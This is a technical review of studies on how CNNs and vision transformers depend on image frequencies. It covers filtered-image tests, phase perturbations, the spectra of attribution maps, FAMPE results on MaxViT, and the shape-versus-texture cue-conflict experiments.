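Sensitivity to single waves seems connected to convolution. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reported that CNNs have sensitive spots in the frequency domain, while fully connected networks mostly do not. Changes to single pixels almost never fooled the CNNs. The link to convolution agrees with the experiments of Caro and colleagues, in which networks became biased towards high frequencies only when small kernels were shared across positions.

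Heat maps show a less clear split between CNNs and transformers. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), a ViT was robust to most waves, while the CNN ResNet50V2 made many errors at high frequencies. But BiT, another CNN, was about as robust as the ViT. Both BiT and the ViT had trained on a larger dataset before ImageNet, which the paper suggests is one reason for their robustness.

In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues drew the same kind of map for ViT-B, the standard mid-sized ViT, trained on ImageNet alone. The model was highly sensitive to the high-frequency waves on the map. Park and Kim's ViT tolerated high-frequency noise, but both results may be correct, because this map too stops at 31 cycles per image, whereas Park and Kim's noise went up to 112. A ViT could be vulnerable to stripes at 30 cycles and still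 be unaffected by much finer noise.

A network that tolerates waves in one frequency band can also fail on a realistic disturbance in that band. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that had the same average spectrum as fog. This made it more robust to low-frequency waves, which dominate fog, but worse at recognizing objects in foggy images. In the heaviest fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network with ordinary training. Fog fades the object as well as adding brightness, which random noise with the same spectrum doesn't do.

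### Dividing the spectrum by energy

Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argued that earlier experimenters had chosen their cut-offs by intuition and often ignored the uneven distribution of energy across frequencies. They divided the spectrum into rings of equal energy, excluding average brightness, then removed one ring at a time from the test images of four datasets and measured how much accuracy three families of CNN (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) lost.

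The dataset mattered much more than the network. On CIFAR-10, the third and fourth of five frequency rings affected accuracy more than the lower ones, and on SVHN the second and third did. The lower rings mattered more on 160-pixel ImageNet photographs in nine broad animal classes and, broadly, on a set of faces. On each dataset, the three network families had similarly shaped curves, and depth had little effect. Abello and colleagues found no clear evidence for or against a high-frequency bias and thought that "mid-frequency" described their results better. Because the preference shifts so much between datasets, it is unlikely to come from convolution alone.

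The rings have equal energy only in the sense used by Abello and colleagues, who define a frequency's energy as its amplitude rather than its amplitude squared. If amplitude falls as one over frequency, rings with equal total amplitude are about equally wide, and the lowest of ten holds roughly half the energy as usually defined. This would explain why removing the higher rings distorted the images less. When they divided the loss of accuracy by the squared distortion, the result was largest for middle or high frequencies on every dataset, including ImageNet. Which ring matters most therefore depends on whether the loss of accuracy is adjusted for the size of the distortion.

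Removing a band that holds more energy changes an image more, so *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts the filter for each band until every filtered image differs from its original by the same amount. In tests on two versions of InternVL3, a model that processes both images and text, accuracy tended to fall most when the suppressed band was one in which the model was best at detecting faint patterns. The same adjustment would make comparisons between CNNs and transformers easier to interpret.

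### CNNs and transformers on filtered photographs

Bai and colleagues made the comparison that best supports the common view. They tested ViT-B, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all trained with the same augmentations, on filtered ImageNet photographs. On unfiltered photographs, ViT-B scored 82.0%, ResNet-50 79.8% and ResNet-101 81.6%. ViT-B did better than both ResNets on low-pass images but worse on high-pass images. The comparison with ResNet-101 is more informative because the two networks differ by only 0.4 points on unfiltered photographs, which can hardly explain why their ranking reverses between the two filters.

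They varied the cut-off by changing the size of the filter. A low-pass filter of size 60 keeps frequencies up to 30 cycles per image in each direction, while a high-pass filter of size 60 removes everything up to 82. (The printed formula takes a minimum where a square region requires a maximum. Used literally, it would define a cross, and the "low-pass" images would still contain very fine horizontal and vertical stripes.)

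The training recipes may have differed in other ways. ViT-B trained for 300 epochs, whereas a ResNet-50 with the same accuracy of 79.8% trained for 800 in a later experiment in the same paper.

Bai and colleagues also compared ViT-B with three newer transformers. ConViT encourages some of its attention heads to behave like convolutions, and Swin and Twins use feature maps at several scales. All four networks did about equally well on low-pass images, but the three newer ones did better than ViT-B on high-pass images. Convolution-like attention and multi-scale maps therefore seem to make up for at least part of ViT-B's weakness on high-pass images. The networks in the *RecConv* test also differed much more on high-pass images than on low-pass ones.

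Swin and Twins made better use of high frequencies than the standard ViT, plausibly because their token grids are finer. This result contradicts the common view that multi-scale networks, like ViTs, use low frequencies. It matters for MaxViT, which is also a multi-scale network.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, also found that low-pass filtering reduced the accuracy of ResNets much more than that of ViTs. They interpreted this as evidence that ResNets rely more on high-frequency texture, but the filtering also removes sharp outlines. They also used pretrained networks from several public collections, so the training recipes were not matched.

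Another experiment by Ghiasi and colleagues suggests that ViTs may cope better with missing information in general. They covered either the object or its surroundings and checked whether the correct class was among a network's five best guesses. With only the background visible, ViT-B/16 succeeded on 31.6% of images and ResNet-50 on 18.7%. With only the object visible, the figures were 95.6% and 89.7%. A network that does better in both cases might also do better when blur removes fine detail, even if it has no preference for low frequencies. But a general tolerance of missing information can't explain ViT-B's poor results on high-pass images in the experiments of Bai and colleagues.

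In *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) concluded that the CNNs and transformers they tested all mainly used low and middle frequencies, and that the more accurate networks gained their advantage at those frequencies. They tested ResNets, MobileNetV3, EfficientNets, ViT and Swin on filtered 224-pixel ImageNet photographs. As they raised the low-pass cut-off, accuracy increased slowly up to 7 cycles per image, quickly from 7 to 56, and slowly again above 56. As they raised the high-pass cut-off, accuracy fell steeply before the cut-off reached 28 cycles.

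Some of their own figures show that their claim that high frequencies have little influence is too strong. One network's accuracy fell from 73.2% with almost all frequencies present to 72.8% when frequencies above 105 cycles were removed, 69.4% with the cut-off at 85 cycles, 63.1% at 65 and 53.1% at 45. The results can also be consistent with those of Bai and colleagues, because two networks may both get most of their accuracy from low and middle frequencies and still differ in how much they can recognize from high frequencies.

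Zhang and colleagues also found large differences between classes and between images of the same class, which a single cut-off for a whole dataset averages over. When they enlarged a spider within its picture, the network's sensitivity shifted to lower frequencies, as expected if it used the same features at a larger size. Adding high frequencies lowered accuracy on barn spiders, because the network began to mistake the spiders for a species of harvestman.

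The comparison is harder to summarize for more recent networks. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) tested 43 classifiers on 1,200 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes. They used Gaussian blur as the low-pass filter and subtracted a blurred copy from the original for the high-pass filter. In their example images, the low-pass filter halves amplitude at about 5 cycles per image and the high-pass filter at about 28. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent, averaged over several strengths of each change.

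| Network | Type | Reduced contrast | High-pass | Low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CNN | 67.0 | 23.0 | 54.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 86.5 | 80.0 | 73.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 86.9 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 84.5 | 56.4 | 70.9 |
| ConvFormer | convolution only | 85.0 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| CAFormer | convolution, then attention | 86.8 | 69.6 | 72.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | CNN | 77.4 | 56.3 | 58.0 |
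| CLIP ViT-B/32 | transformer | 79.9 | 52.3 | 74.9 |

ConvNeXt-L did better than ViT-B/16 and Swin-B with both filters, but it is also a larger network. EVA-02 L, a large transformer, did slightly better still, at 82.7% on high-pass images and 74.5% on low-pass ones. Two CNNs, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-L, differ by 57 points on high-pass images, far more than ViT-B/16 differs from either Swin-B or ConvNeXt-L.

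The two CLIP networks are a fairer comparison, because both learned by matching images with captions. Their results fit the common view well. The transformer did 17 points better on low-pass images, and the CNN did 4 points better on high-pass images. ConvFormer and CAFormer have the same overall layout, but only CAFormer uses attention. But CAFormer did better with both filters, and its advantage was largest on high-pass images. If attention simply moved a network's reliance towards low frequencies, we would expect CAFormer to do worse on those images.

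### Vulnerability to changes in phase

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) used adversarial perturbations to measure which parts of an image a network is most sensitive to. They looked for small changes to an image's amplitudes, phases or pixel values that would alter the prediction, and compared how visible these changes had to be. Earlier studies had mostly changed pixel values, which tends to produce high-frequency patterns, and Kim and colleagues suspected that this put CNNs at a disadvantage.

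The results support that suspicion. The ResNets were most sensitive to changes in pixel values, whereas the ViTs and Swin-B were most sensitive to changes in phase. When the changes were large enough to cause frequent errors, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but less robust to changes in phase and amplitude. With very small changes, these patterns disappeared.

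The phase changes that fooled ResNet-50 were concentrated at high frequencies, while those that fooled ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-S were mainly at low frequencies. Shifting the phase of a low-frequency wave moves broad areas of light and dark, so this result is direct evidence that the transformers were sensitive to coarse structure. When Kim and colleagues allowed phase changes only in the highest band, ViT-B was harder to fool than with no restriction, and ResNet-50 was easier to fool.

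The ResNet-50 result also reveals a weakness of the method. A search over the whole spectrum includes every change available to a search over one band, so the best change in the whole spectrum must be at least as effective as the best change in any band. The unrestricted search evidently missed some of the most effective changes. Measurements of this kind therefore depend on both the network and how well the search works.

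Training could also explain some of the difference. Unlike the ResNets, the transformers had trained on a much larger version of ImageNet before the standard one. However, networks trained only on the standard version showed similar trends, so the larger dataset is not the whole explanation. DeiT-S behaved more like a ResNet, which Kim and colleagues attribute to distillation, in which it learned to reproduce the predictions of a CNN teacher. A version trained without a teacher was more vulnerable to phase changes, like the other transformers.

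How vulnerable transformers are to phase changes depends on the type of change. In tests by Heinert and colleagues, random phase noise left ViT-B/16 with 55.7% accuracy and ConvNeXt-L with 55.8%. Kim and colleagues found that transformers are especially vulnerable to phase changes designed for a particular network, which can concentrate on the frequencies where that network is weakest.

The same paper also combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of the mixed images to the phase image's class and 0.3% to the amplitude image's class. ResNet-50 assigned 2.0% and 0.1%, so it usually chose a third class. Both networks chose the phase image's class far more often than the amplitude image's, but only ViT-B often recognized the object despite the wrong amplitudes. Because the experiment exchanged amplitudes at all frequencies at once, it does not show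 whether ViT-B relied on coarse structure or fine detail.

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which all contain small images. They took perturbed images that a network misclassified, removed their high frequencies and then gradually restored them. With only low frequencies present, CNNs classified the perturbed images about as well as equally blurred originals. A gap in accuracy appeared as the middle and high frequencies were restored. ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B already had a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points at low and middle frequencies.

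In both experiments, the most damaging changes lie at lower frequencies for transformers than for CNNs, as Caro and colleagues had also found. Like all adversarial tests, these experiments measure which frequencies most easily mislead a network, and those are not necessarily the ones it normally uses.

### Unfamiliar images and training recipes

Accuracy can fall on filtered photographs because they have lost useful information or because they look unlike anything the network was trained on. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by training a network from scratch on low-pass images. With a cut-off of 45 cycles per image, it scored 70.6%, while a network trained on ordinary photographs scored 53.1%. Most of the 20 points that the ordinary network lost were therefore due to unfamiliarity. The ordinary network relied on the missing frequencies, but another network could learn to do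 nearly as well without them.

High-pass images are also unfamiliar because most of their energy is gone and only a faint pattern remains. Yin and colleagues had to increase the contrast of such images before people could see what was in them. A network may therefore fail on high-pass images because it performs poorly at low contrast, even if it normally uses fine detail. The results of Heinert and colleagues fit this explanation. Of the 20 networks in their main comparison, the four that did worst at reduced contrast (VGG-19, Inception v3, DPN-92 and SENet-154) also did worst on high-pass images.

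Training on filtered images can improve a network's accuracy on them without any change to its architecture. When Jo and Bengio trained their 200-layer CNN on a mixture of ordinary and filtered CIFAR-10 images, its error on low-pass images fell from 23.4% to 7.3%, while its error on ordinary images hardly changed (from 5.2% to 5.4%). A low-pass test will therefore favour a network trained on blurred images over one that was not, whatever their architectures. Blurring the input can also change how a network's behaviour compares with people's, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) discusses.

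Augmentations that don't blur the image can also change a network's sensitivity to different frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images made a CNN more robust to high-frequency waves and less robust to the lowest ones. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes networks trained with such noise as biased towards low frequencies, and states that CutOut, which masks part of each image, encourages reliance on edges and textures. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) used gradients to measure how strongly a network responds to tiny changes at each frequency. They concluded that this sensitivity depends on the dataset and the training method as well as on the architecture.

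Bai and colleagues tested three augmentations on a ViT. CutMix replaces a region of one image with a patch from another, Mixup blends two whole images, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen transformations. CutMix helped most on low-pass images and RandAugment least, while on high-pass images the order was reversed. Standard training recipes for transformers include all three, so the balance between them can affect how much a ViT appears to rely on low frequencies.

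Two changes to training improved ViT-B's use of high frequencies, where it was weakest, without changing its self-attention layers or 16-pixel patches. Learning from a CNN teacher raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 82.0% to 83.6%, mostly through better use of high frequencies. In a separate experiment, training on images with high-frequency adversarial perturbations improved its results on high-pass images and raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs to 83.0%, compared with 81.9% when the perturbations were low-frequency.

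## Attribution studies of the frequencies behind a prediction

Attribution methods map how much each pixel of an ordinary photograph contributed to a model's prediction, rather than filter photographs and measure the loss of accuracy.

### The spectrum of an attribution map

Let $f(x)$ be the score that a network gives the class "tabby cat" for an image $x$. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $x$ contains one derivative for each pixel value, measuring how fast the score changes as that value increases. A single backward pass from the output to the image computes them all. The derivatives, arranged in the image's grid, form a saliency map, the simplest kind of attribution map.

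Saliency maps look grainy, and researchers have developed several methods to improve them. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a neutral image, such as a black one, to the photograph, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.

An attribution map is a grid of numbers, so it has a Fourier spectrum. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of pixel weights. If the weights form a wave with 10 cycles per image, the classifier responds only to that wave, and the gradient has the same 10 cycles.

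Common processing steps break this match. Many saliency maps show absolute values, which turn the wave's negative half-cycles into positive ones, so a wave that repeats 10 times produces a map that repeats 20 times. Absolute values can also hide the pattern entirely. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, the finest possible pattern, the map is flat. Integrated Gradients, starting from black, multiplies the weights by the photograph. If the photograph contains the same 10-cycle wave, the product also repeats 20 times, because $\cos^2\theta=(1+\cos 2\theta)/2$.

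### A comparison of more than 150 networks

Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, used map spectra to compare more than 150 networks from Timm, a public library of pretrained image models. They made maps with all three methods. For each frequency $\omega$, they added up the map's energy over all directions and divided it by the total to get a share $\bar E(\omega)$. Their score is the average frequency, weighted by these shares. For a 224-pixel map it is

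$$\Lambda=\sum_{\omega=1}^{111}\omega\,\bar E(\omega)$$

If 80% of a map's energy is at 5 cycles per image and 20% is at 50, its score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14. A map with all its energy at 14 cycles gets the same score. A map of random noise scores 56. A map whose amplitude falls as one over frequency, as in a typical photograph, scores about 3.

The score fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, and Garity and colleagues concluded that better networks depend more on low frequencies. At equal accuracy, transformers scored somewhat lower than CNNs. The researchers call this difference slight in the text, but in the graph's caption they call the transformers' preference for low frequencies pronounced.

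The direction of the architecture effect agrees with the common view, but the effect adds to a trend found in both families. Networks of equal accuracy can also differ in their training data and augmentation, which could change the gradients.

Garity and colleagues tested the same networks on images made by exchanging phases among 5,000 ImageNet pictures. They measured how often each network recognized the object in the picture that supplied the phases. More accurate networks did better, and transformers generally did better than CNNs. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues, in which ViT-B classified images by their phases far more often than ResNet-50 did. The best networks reached only about half of human performance.

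Success on mixed pictures also correlated with shape bias. Garity and colleagues present this as a link between shape bias and low frequencies, but it is better evidence that shape-biased networks use the arrangement of an image's parts, including the positions of sharp edges. The graph plots shape bias against the phase-mixing results, not the frequency score, and the test exchanged phases at all frequencies at once.

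### High frequencies created by the gradient

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) argued in *Saliency Strikes Back* that much of the high-frequency content in gradients is an artefact of how networks shrink their feature maps. This is the main objection to the frequency score, and two of the paper's authors, Thomas Fel and Thomas Serre, also worked on the score.

Suppose a gradient of 4 reaches a 2-by-2 max-pooling window during the backward pass. Only the largest value in the window affected the output, so its position receives the whole 4 and the other three receive 0. Average pooling would give each position a gradient of 1. Max pooling turns a smooth gradient into isolated spikes, which contain many high frequencies.

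Strided convolution, which moves its kernel several positions at a time, has a similar effect. A kernel three positions wide that moves two positions at a time covers every second position twice and the others once, so the gradient alternates even if everything else is uniform.

Muzellec and colleagues tracked the gradient's spectrum backwards through ResNet-50 and found that its high-frequency content increased sharply at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 showed almost the same profile, so the pattern can't come from anything the network learned. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the increase. They found similar increases in VGG-16, where the convolutions between the pooling steps smoothed the gradient.

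They also tested whether the high frequencies matter for predicting the network's behaviour. For a small change $\varepsilon$ to the image, the gradient predicts a new score of

$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

For ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a ViT, removing high frequencies from the gradient made this prediction only slightly worse, while replacing the gradient with zeros, noise or a shuffled version made it much worse. But this result depends on the changes tested. If $\varepsilon$ has little high-frequency content, the gradient's high frequencies contribute little to the product, and removing them would barely affect the prediction even in a network that is sensitive to fine detail.

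FORGrad, the method they built on this finding, applies a low-pass filter to the gradient before making the map. It chooses the cut-off that maximizes the map's faithfulness, defined as the Insertion Score minus the Deletion Score. The Insertion Score is the network's average confidence in the class as the photograph's pixels are added to an uninformative image in the order the map ranks them. The Deletion Score is the average confidence as pixels are removed from the photograph in the same order, so a good map lowers this score by making confidence fall quickly.

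For plain saliency maps, filtering raised faithfulness from 0.18 to 0.28 on ResNet-50 but only from 0.09 to 0.10 on the ViT. With SmoothGrad, it rose by 0.14 on ResNet-50 and 0.06 on the ViT. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that the ViT benefits less because it has no max pooling or striding and its gradients are already smoother. If so, the slightly lower frequency scores of transformers may reflect cleaner gradients rather than the use of coarser image features.

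Transformer gradients also contain artifacts, though, because the patch embedding also works like a strided convolution. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares a ViT-B/16 with two ResNets under the same fine-tuning procedure, and the ViT's maps consistently show a grid of 16-pixel patches. The patch size both removes high frequencies from the map, because the value is often nearly uniform within a patch, and adds some at the borders between patches.

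Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue the opposite, that grainy gradients show a real dependence on high-frequency information. Their measure, expected frequency, is nearly the same as the score of Garity and colleagues. ReLU, the usual nonlinear step, has a sharp corner at zero. The team trained otherwise identical networks with this corner rounded by varying amounts. Networks with sharper corners had higher expected frequency on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet at two resolutions.

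The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A gradient describes exactly how a network responds to tiny changes in the image, so its fine detail isn't an error. But the theory of Mehrpanah and colleagues starts from the frequency of the learned function, the kind that spectral bias concerns, and a theorem for images with strongly correlated pixels links this frequency to fine detail in the gradient. An abrupt response to tiny changes therefore doesn't imply that fur or whiskers determined the prediction. The activation function is another confounder in their experiment, since ResNets use ReLU and standard ViTs use GELU, a smooth alternative.

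*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies and that averaging over perturbed inputs, as SmoothGrad does, weakens them. The gradient amplifies them because the derivative of $\sin(kx)$ is $k\cos(kx)$, so a component that oscillates ten times as fast gets ten times the weight. The average frequency of an attribution map therefore depends on the explanation method as well as the network, and its absolute value isn't meaningful even for a single method.

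### Attributing a decision to waves

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, give an importance score to each wave in the image instead of using the attribution map's spectrum. One advantage is that a wave can be removed by setting its amplitude to zero, whereas removing a pixel requires a replacement colour, and a network can respond to that colour even if it is black or grey.

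Their method keeps the network fixed and adjusts the image by gradient descent so that the network becomes more confident. It then compares the Fourier transforms of the original image, $F$, and the adjusted one, $F'$. The score of each wave is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}(F\,\overline{F'})}{|F|}-|F|$$

where the bar marks the complex conjugate. Waves that the adjustment strengthens get higher scores, and waves that it weakens get lower ones.

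Liu and colleagues found that keeping only the highest-scoring 4% of waves preserved ViT-B/32's decision for 80% of ImageNet images. ResNet-50 needed 15% for the same result. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 50,176 waves per colour channel, so 4% is about 2,000. If those were the lowest frequencies, they would extend to 22 cycles per image in each direction, and ResNet-50's 15% would extend to 43.

But the percentages include waves of any frequency. The ViT may also need fewer waves because it is more robust to missing information in general, as it was when Ghiasi and colleagues covered parts of the image.

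The score also favours strong waves by construction. If the adjustment changes nothing, $F'$ equals $F$ and the formula reduces to $|F|$, the wave's amplitude. On CIFAR-10, ranking waves by energy alone did almost as well as the full method. The measure was the gap between removing the least important waves first and removing the most important first. For a ResNet-18, this gap was 6.34 with the energy ranking, 6.59 with the full method and only 2.79 with a ranking by frequency. Strong waves in a photograph are mostly low-frequency, but strength evidently identified the useful waves better than low frequency did.

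### FAMPE and the evidence on MaxViT

*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025, since revised) is the attribution study that includes MaxViT. Its method, FAMPE, extends AttEXplore, an attribution method that disturbs all image frequencies alike. FAMPE aims to produce more faithful attribution maps by disturbing low and high frequencies separately.

The method first sets a boundary between low and high frequencies for each image. The boundary is the smallest radius in the Fourier spectrum that encloses a fixed share of the image's energy, 90% in the reported settings. It is lower for a photograph of an empty sky than for one of a gravel path, so "high frequency" starts at a different number of cycles in each image.

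FAMPE then makes random variants of the image. It adds a little noise to the pixels, takes the Fourier transform and multiplies it by

$$\alpha\,M_{\text{low}}\,\mathcal N_1(1,\sigma)+(1-\alpha)\,M_{\text{high}}\,\mathcal N_2(1,\sigma)$$

before transforming it back. $M_{\text{low}}$ is a smooth mask that keeps the low band, and $M_{\text{high}}$ keeps the rest. $\mathcal N_1$ and $\mathcal N_2$ are independent random numbers with an average of 1 and a spread of $\sigma$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance: at 0 only the high band remains, and at 1 only the low band.

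At each of ten steps, the method averages the network's gradients over 20 variants of the image and changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes the original class less likely. It multiplies each pixel's change by its average gradient and adds up these products over the ten steps to get the attribution map.

Yavari and colleagues tried eleven values of $\alpha$ on 1,000 ImageNet images and judged the maps mainly by the Insertion Score. The table gives each network's average score, where higher is better.

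| Network | High band only (α = 0) | Equal weights (α = 0.5) | Low band only (α = 1) | Best α | Score at best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.469 | 0.530 | 0.406 | 0.4 | 0.531 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.253 | 0.348 | 0.334 | 0.7 | 0.358 |
| VGG-16 | 0.218 | 0.279 | 0.276 | 0.8 | 0.291 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.429 | 0.404 | 0.357 | 0.1 | 0.442 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.320 | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.8 | 0.503 |

The best balance favours the high band for MaxViT-T and Inception-v3, and the low band for ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16. Inception-v3's preference is very weak, since its best score is only 0.002 above its score at equal weights. MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, the two networks that use attention, differ most clearly and lie near opposite ends of the scale. CNNs and transformers do not form separate groups in these results, and MaxViT-T favours the high band, which the common view associates with CNNs.

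The best $\alpha$ also varied a lot between images, which the averages don't show. For MaxViT-T, it was below 0.5 for about 72% of images and above 0.5 for about 24%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 39% and 52%.

With the best fixed $\alpha$ for each network, FAMPE had a higher Insertion Score than AttEXplore on four of the five networks, by up to 15.4%, and roughly the same score on Inception-v3. A control that disturbed all frequencies alike scored within 0.0026 of AttEXplore, so the improvement comes from treating the bands differently. On MaxViT-T, the maps also pointed to the labelled object more often, by up to 8.1 percentage points. On most of the other networks, a better Insertion Score didn't reliably come with better localization.

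An earlier version of the paper drew stronger conclusions from four networks, which didn't include ViT-B/16. The best $\alpha$ was 0.1 for Inception-v3 and MaxViT-T, and 1.0 for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Yavari and colleagues suggested that multi-scale and attention-based networks benefit from high-frequency perturbations because their features are more varied than those of simple stacked convolutions. ViT-B/16 doesn't fit that explanation, even though it relies on attention throughout.

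The earlier version also reported that images dominated by low frequencies systematically benefit from high-frequency perturbations. The current version finds the two almost independent for MaxViT-T. Of the 1,000 images, 410 had both a low boundary and a low best $\alpha$, compared with about 429 expected by chance.

### Why the best α does not measure frequency reliance

Changing $\alpha$ acts more like filtering the image than like disturbing one band harder, because $\alpha$ scales the image content in each band together with the noise. Suppose a photograph has a low-frequency wave of amplitude 10 and a high-frequency wave of amplitude 2. At $\alpha=0.1$, their average amplitudes in the variants are 1 and 1.8. The noise in each band shrinks by the same factor as the content, so the ratio of noise to content is the same as at $\alpha=0.5$. A best $\alpha$ of 0.1 therefore does not prove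 that MaxViT-T relies on high frequencies.

This leaves the result open to opposite interpretations. The variants at $\alpha=0.1$ contain mostly fine detail, and they may give good maps either because MaxViT-T uses that detail or because they lack the coarse structure it normally uses. Muzellec and colleagues note that gradients often vanish when a network is almost certain of its answer. Weakening the frequencies it depends on most would make it less certain and could restore a useful gradient. In that case, the same $\alpha$ would indicate reliance on low frequencies.

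The Insertion Score can't distinguish between these accounts because it only tests where the important pixels are. Each inserted pixel adds a single point of colour, which contains all frequencies equally. Two maps can rank the pixels of a cat's face in the same order even if one came from the outline of the ears and the other from the fur.

The result also depends on the score. By the Deletion Score, where lower is better, the best $\alpha$ for ViT-B/16 is 0.2 instead of 0.8. Inception-v3 shifts slightly towards the low band, with its lowest scores at $\alpha$ values of 0.7 and 0.9, while ResNet-50 and VGG-16 remain in the low band. By this score, the high band works better for both networks with attention and the low band works better for all three CNNs, which is the reverse of the common view. Yavari and colleagues prioritize Insertion because removing pixels can produce unnatural images,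 but a property of the network should not change with the score used to grade its explanations.

MaxViT-T's result is more stable. Its best $\alpha$ is 0.1 by both scores in the current version of the paper, and in the earlier version it was 0.1 by Insertion and 0 by Deletion. Even at $\alpha=0$, when the variants have lost nearly all their low-frequency content, its maps reach an Insertion Score of 0.429, compared with 0.357 when only the low band remains. MaxViT-T's gradients on high-frequency images therefore help locate the object, which is evidence that the network doesn't ignore fine detail. These scores don't measure how much accuracy it would lose on ordinary photographs without that detail.

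## Shape-versus-texture tests and the disputes over them

The claim that CNNs classify by texture comes mainly from an experiment with altered photographs that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Later papers often restate the result in terms of frequency. For example, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) describes standard CNNs as biased towards local, high-frequency patterns at the expense of global shape. The original experiment did not separate frequencies, so describing the bias as high-frequency is an interpretation. Researchers now also dispute whether CNNs prefer texture at all.

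### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, wanted to decide between two accounts of how CNNs recognize objects. Either a network assembles edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, or it mostly gathers evidence from local textures. They defined texture as an image region with the same statistics everywhere, such as fur, and shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

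The first experiments removed texture from the images. Four CNNs recognized 160 objects on white backgrounds about as well as people did, in both colour and greyscale. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on edge drawings. This was weak evidence that they relied on texture, because they had been trained only on photographs and might have failed on any unfamiliar kind of picture.

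Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that kept natural-looking statistics but contained two conflicting cues. They used style transfer, which takes one image for its content (say, a cat) and another for its texture (say, elephant skin). A trained CNN processes both. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its deeper features match the cat's and its texture statistics match the elephant skin's. For one layer of the CNN, the texture statistics are

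$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $k$. The entry $G_{ij}$ is large if channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly in the same places. Suppose one channel holds the values (2, 0, 1, 0) and another holds (1, 0, 3, 0). Their entry is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and it stays 5 if the four positions trade places in both channels. The statistics thus record which local features occur together, but not where.

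There were 16 categories, such as cat, car, clock and bottle, and five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture. Of these 1,280 images, the analysis left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Geirhos and colleagues mapped each network's 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories and calculated

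$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among the CNNs, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant, with 63.9% confidence. The shape-bias formula ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that both people and networks had trouble recognizing many of the images.

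Geirhos and colleagues also ran three control experiments. In the first, they told people to ignore the textures and go by shape, which hardly changed the results. In the second, they told people to ignore the shapes and go by texture, but people still showed a substantial shape bias. In the third, they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The CNNs' texture bias was less pronounced on these images, but the researchers considered the images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated in them.

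### Training on stylized images

Convolution does not force a network to classify images by texture rather than shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. They used a different style-transfer method from the one behind the test images, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single technique. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. They concluded that the texture bias came from the training data, not the network's design. A larger ResNet trained on Open Images, another large photo collection, also had a texture bias, so the cause is not specific to ImageNet.

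A network trained on photographs can learn to rely on texture because small patches are often enough to identify the class. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of the image and cannot learn how distant parts relate. With patches 9 pixels wide, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% of stylized images when trained and tested on those. The figures for ResNet-50 were 92.9% and 79.0%.

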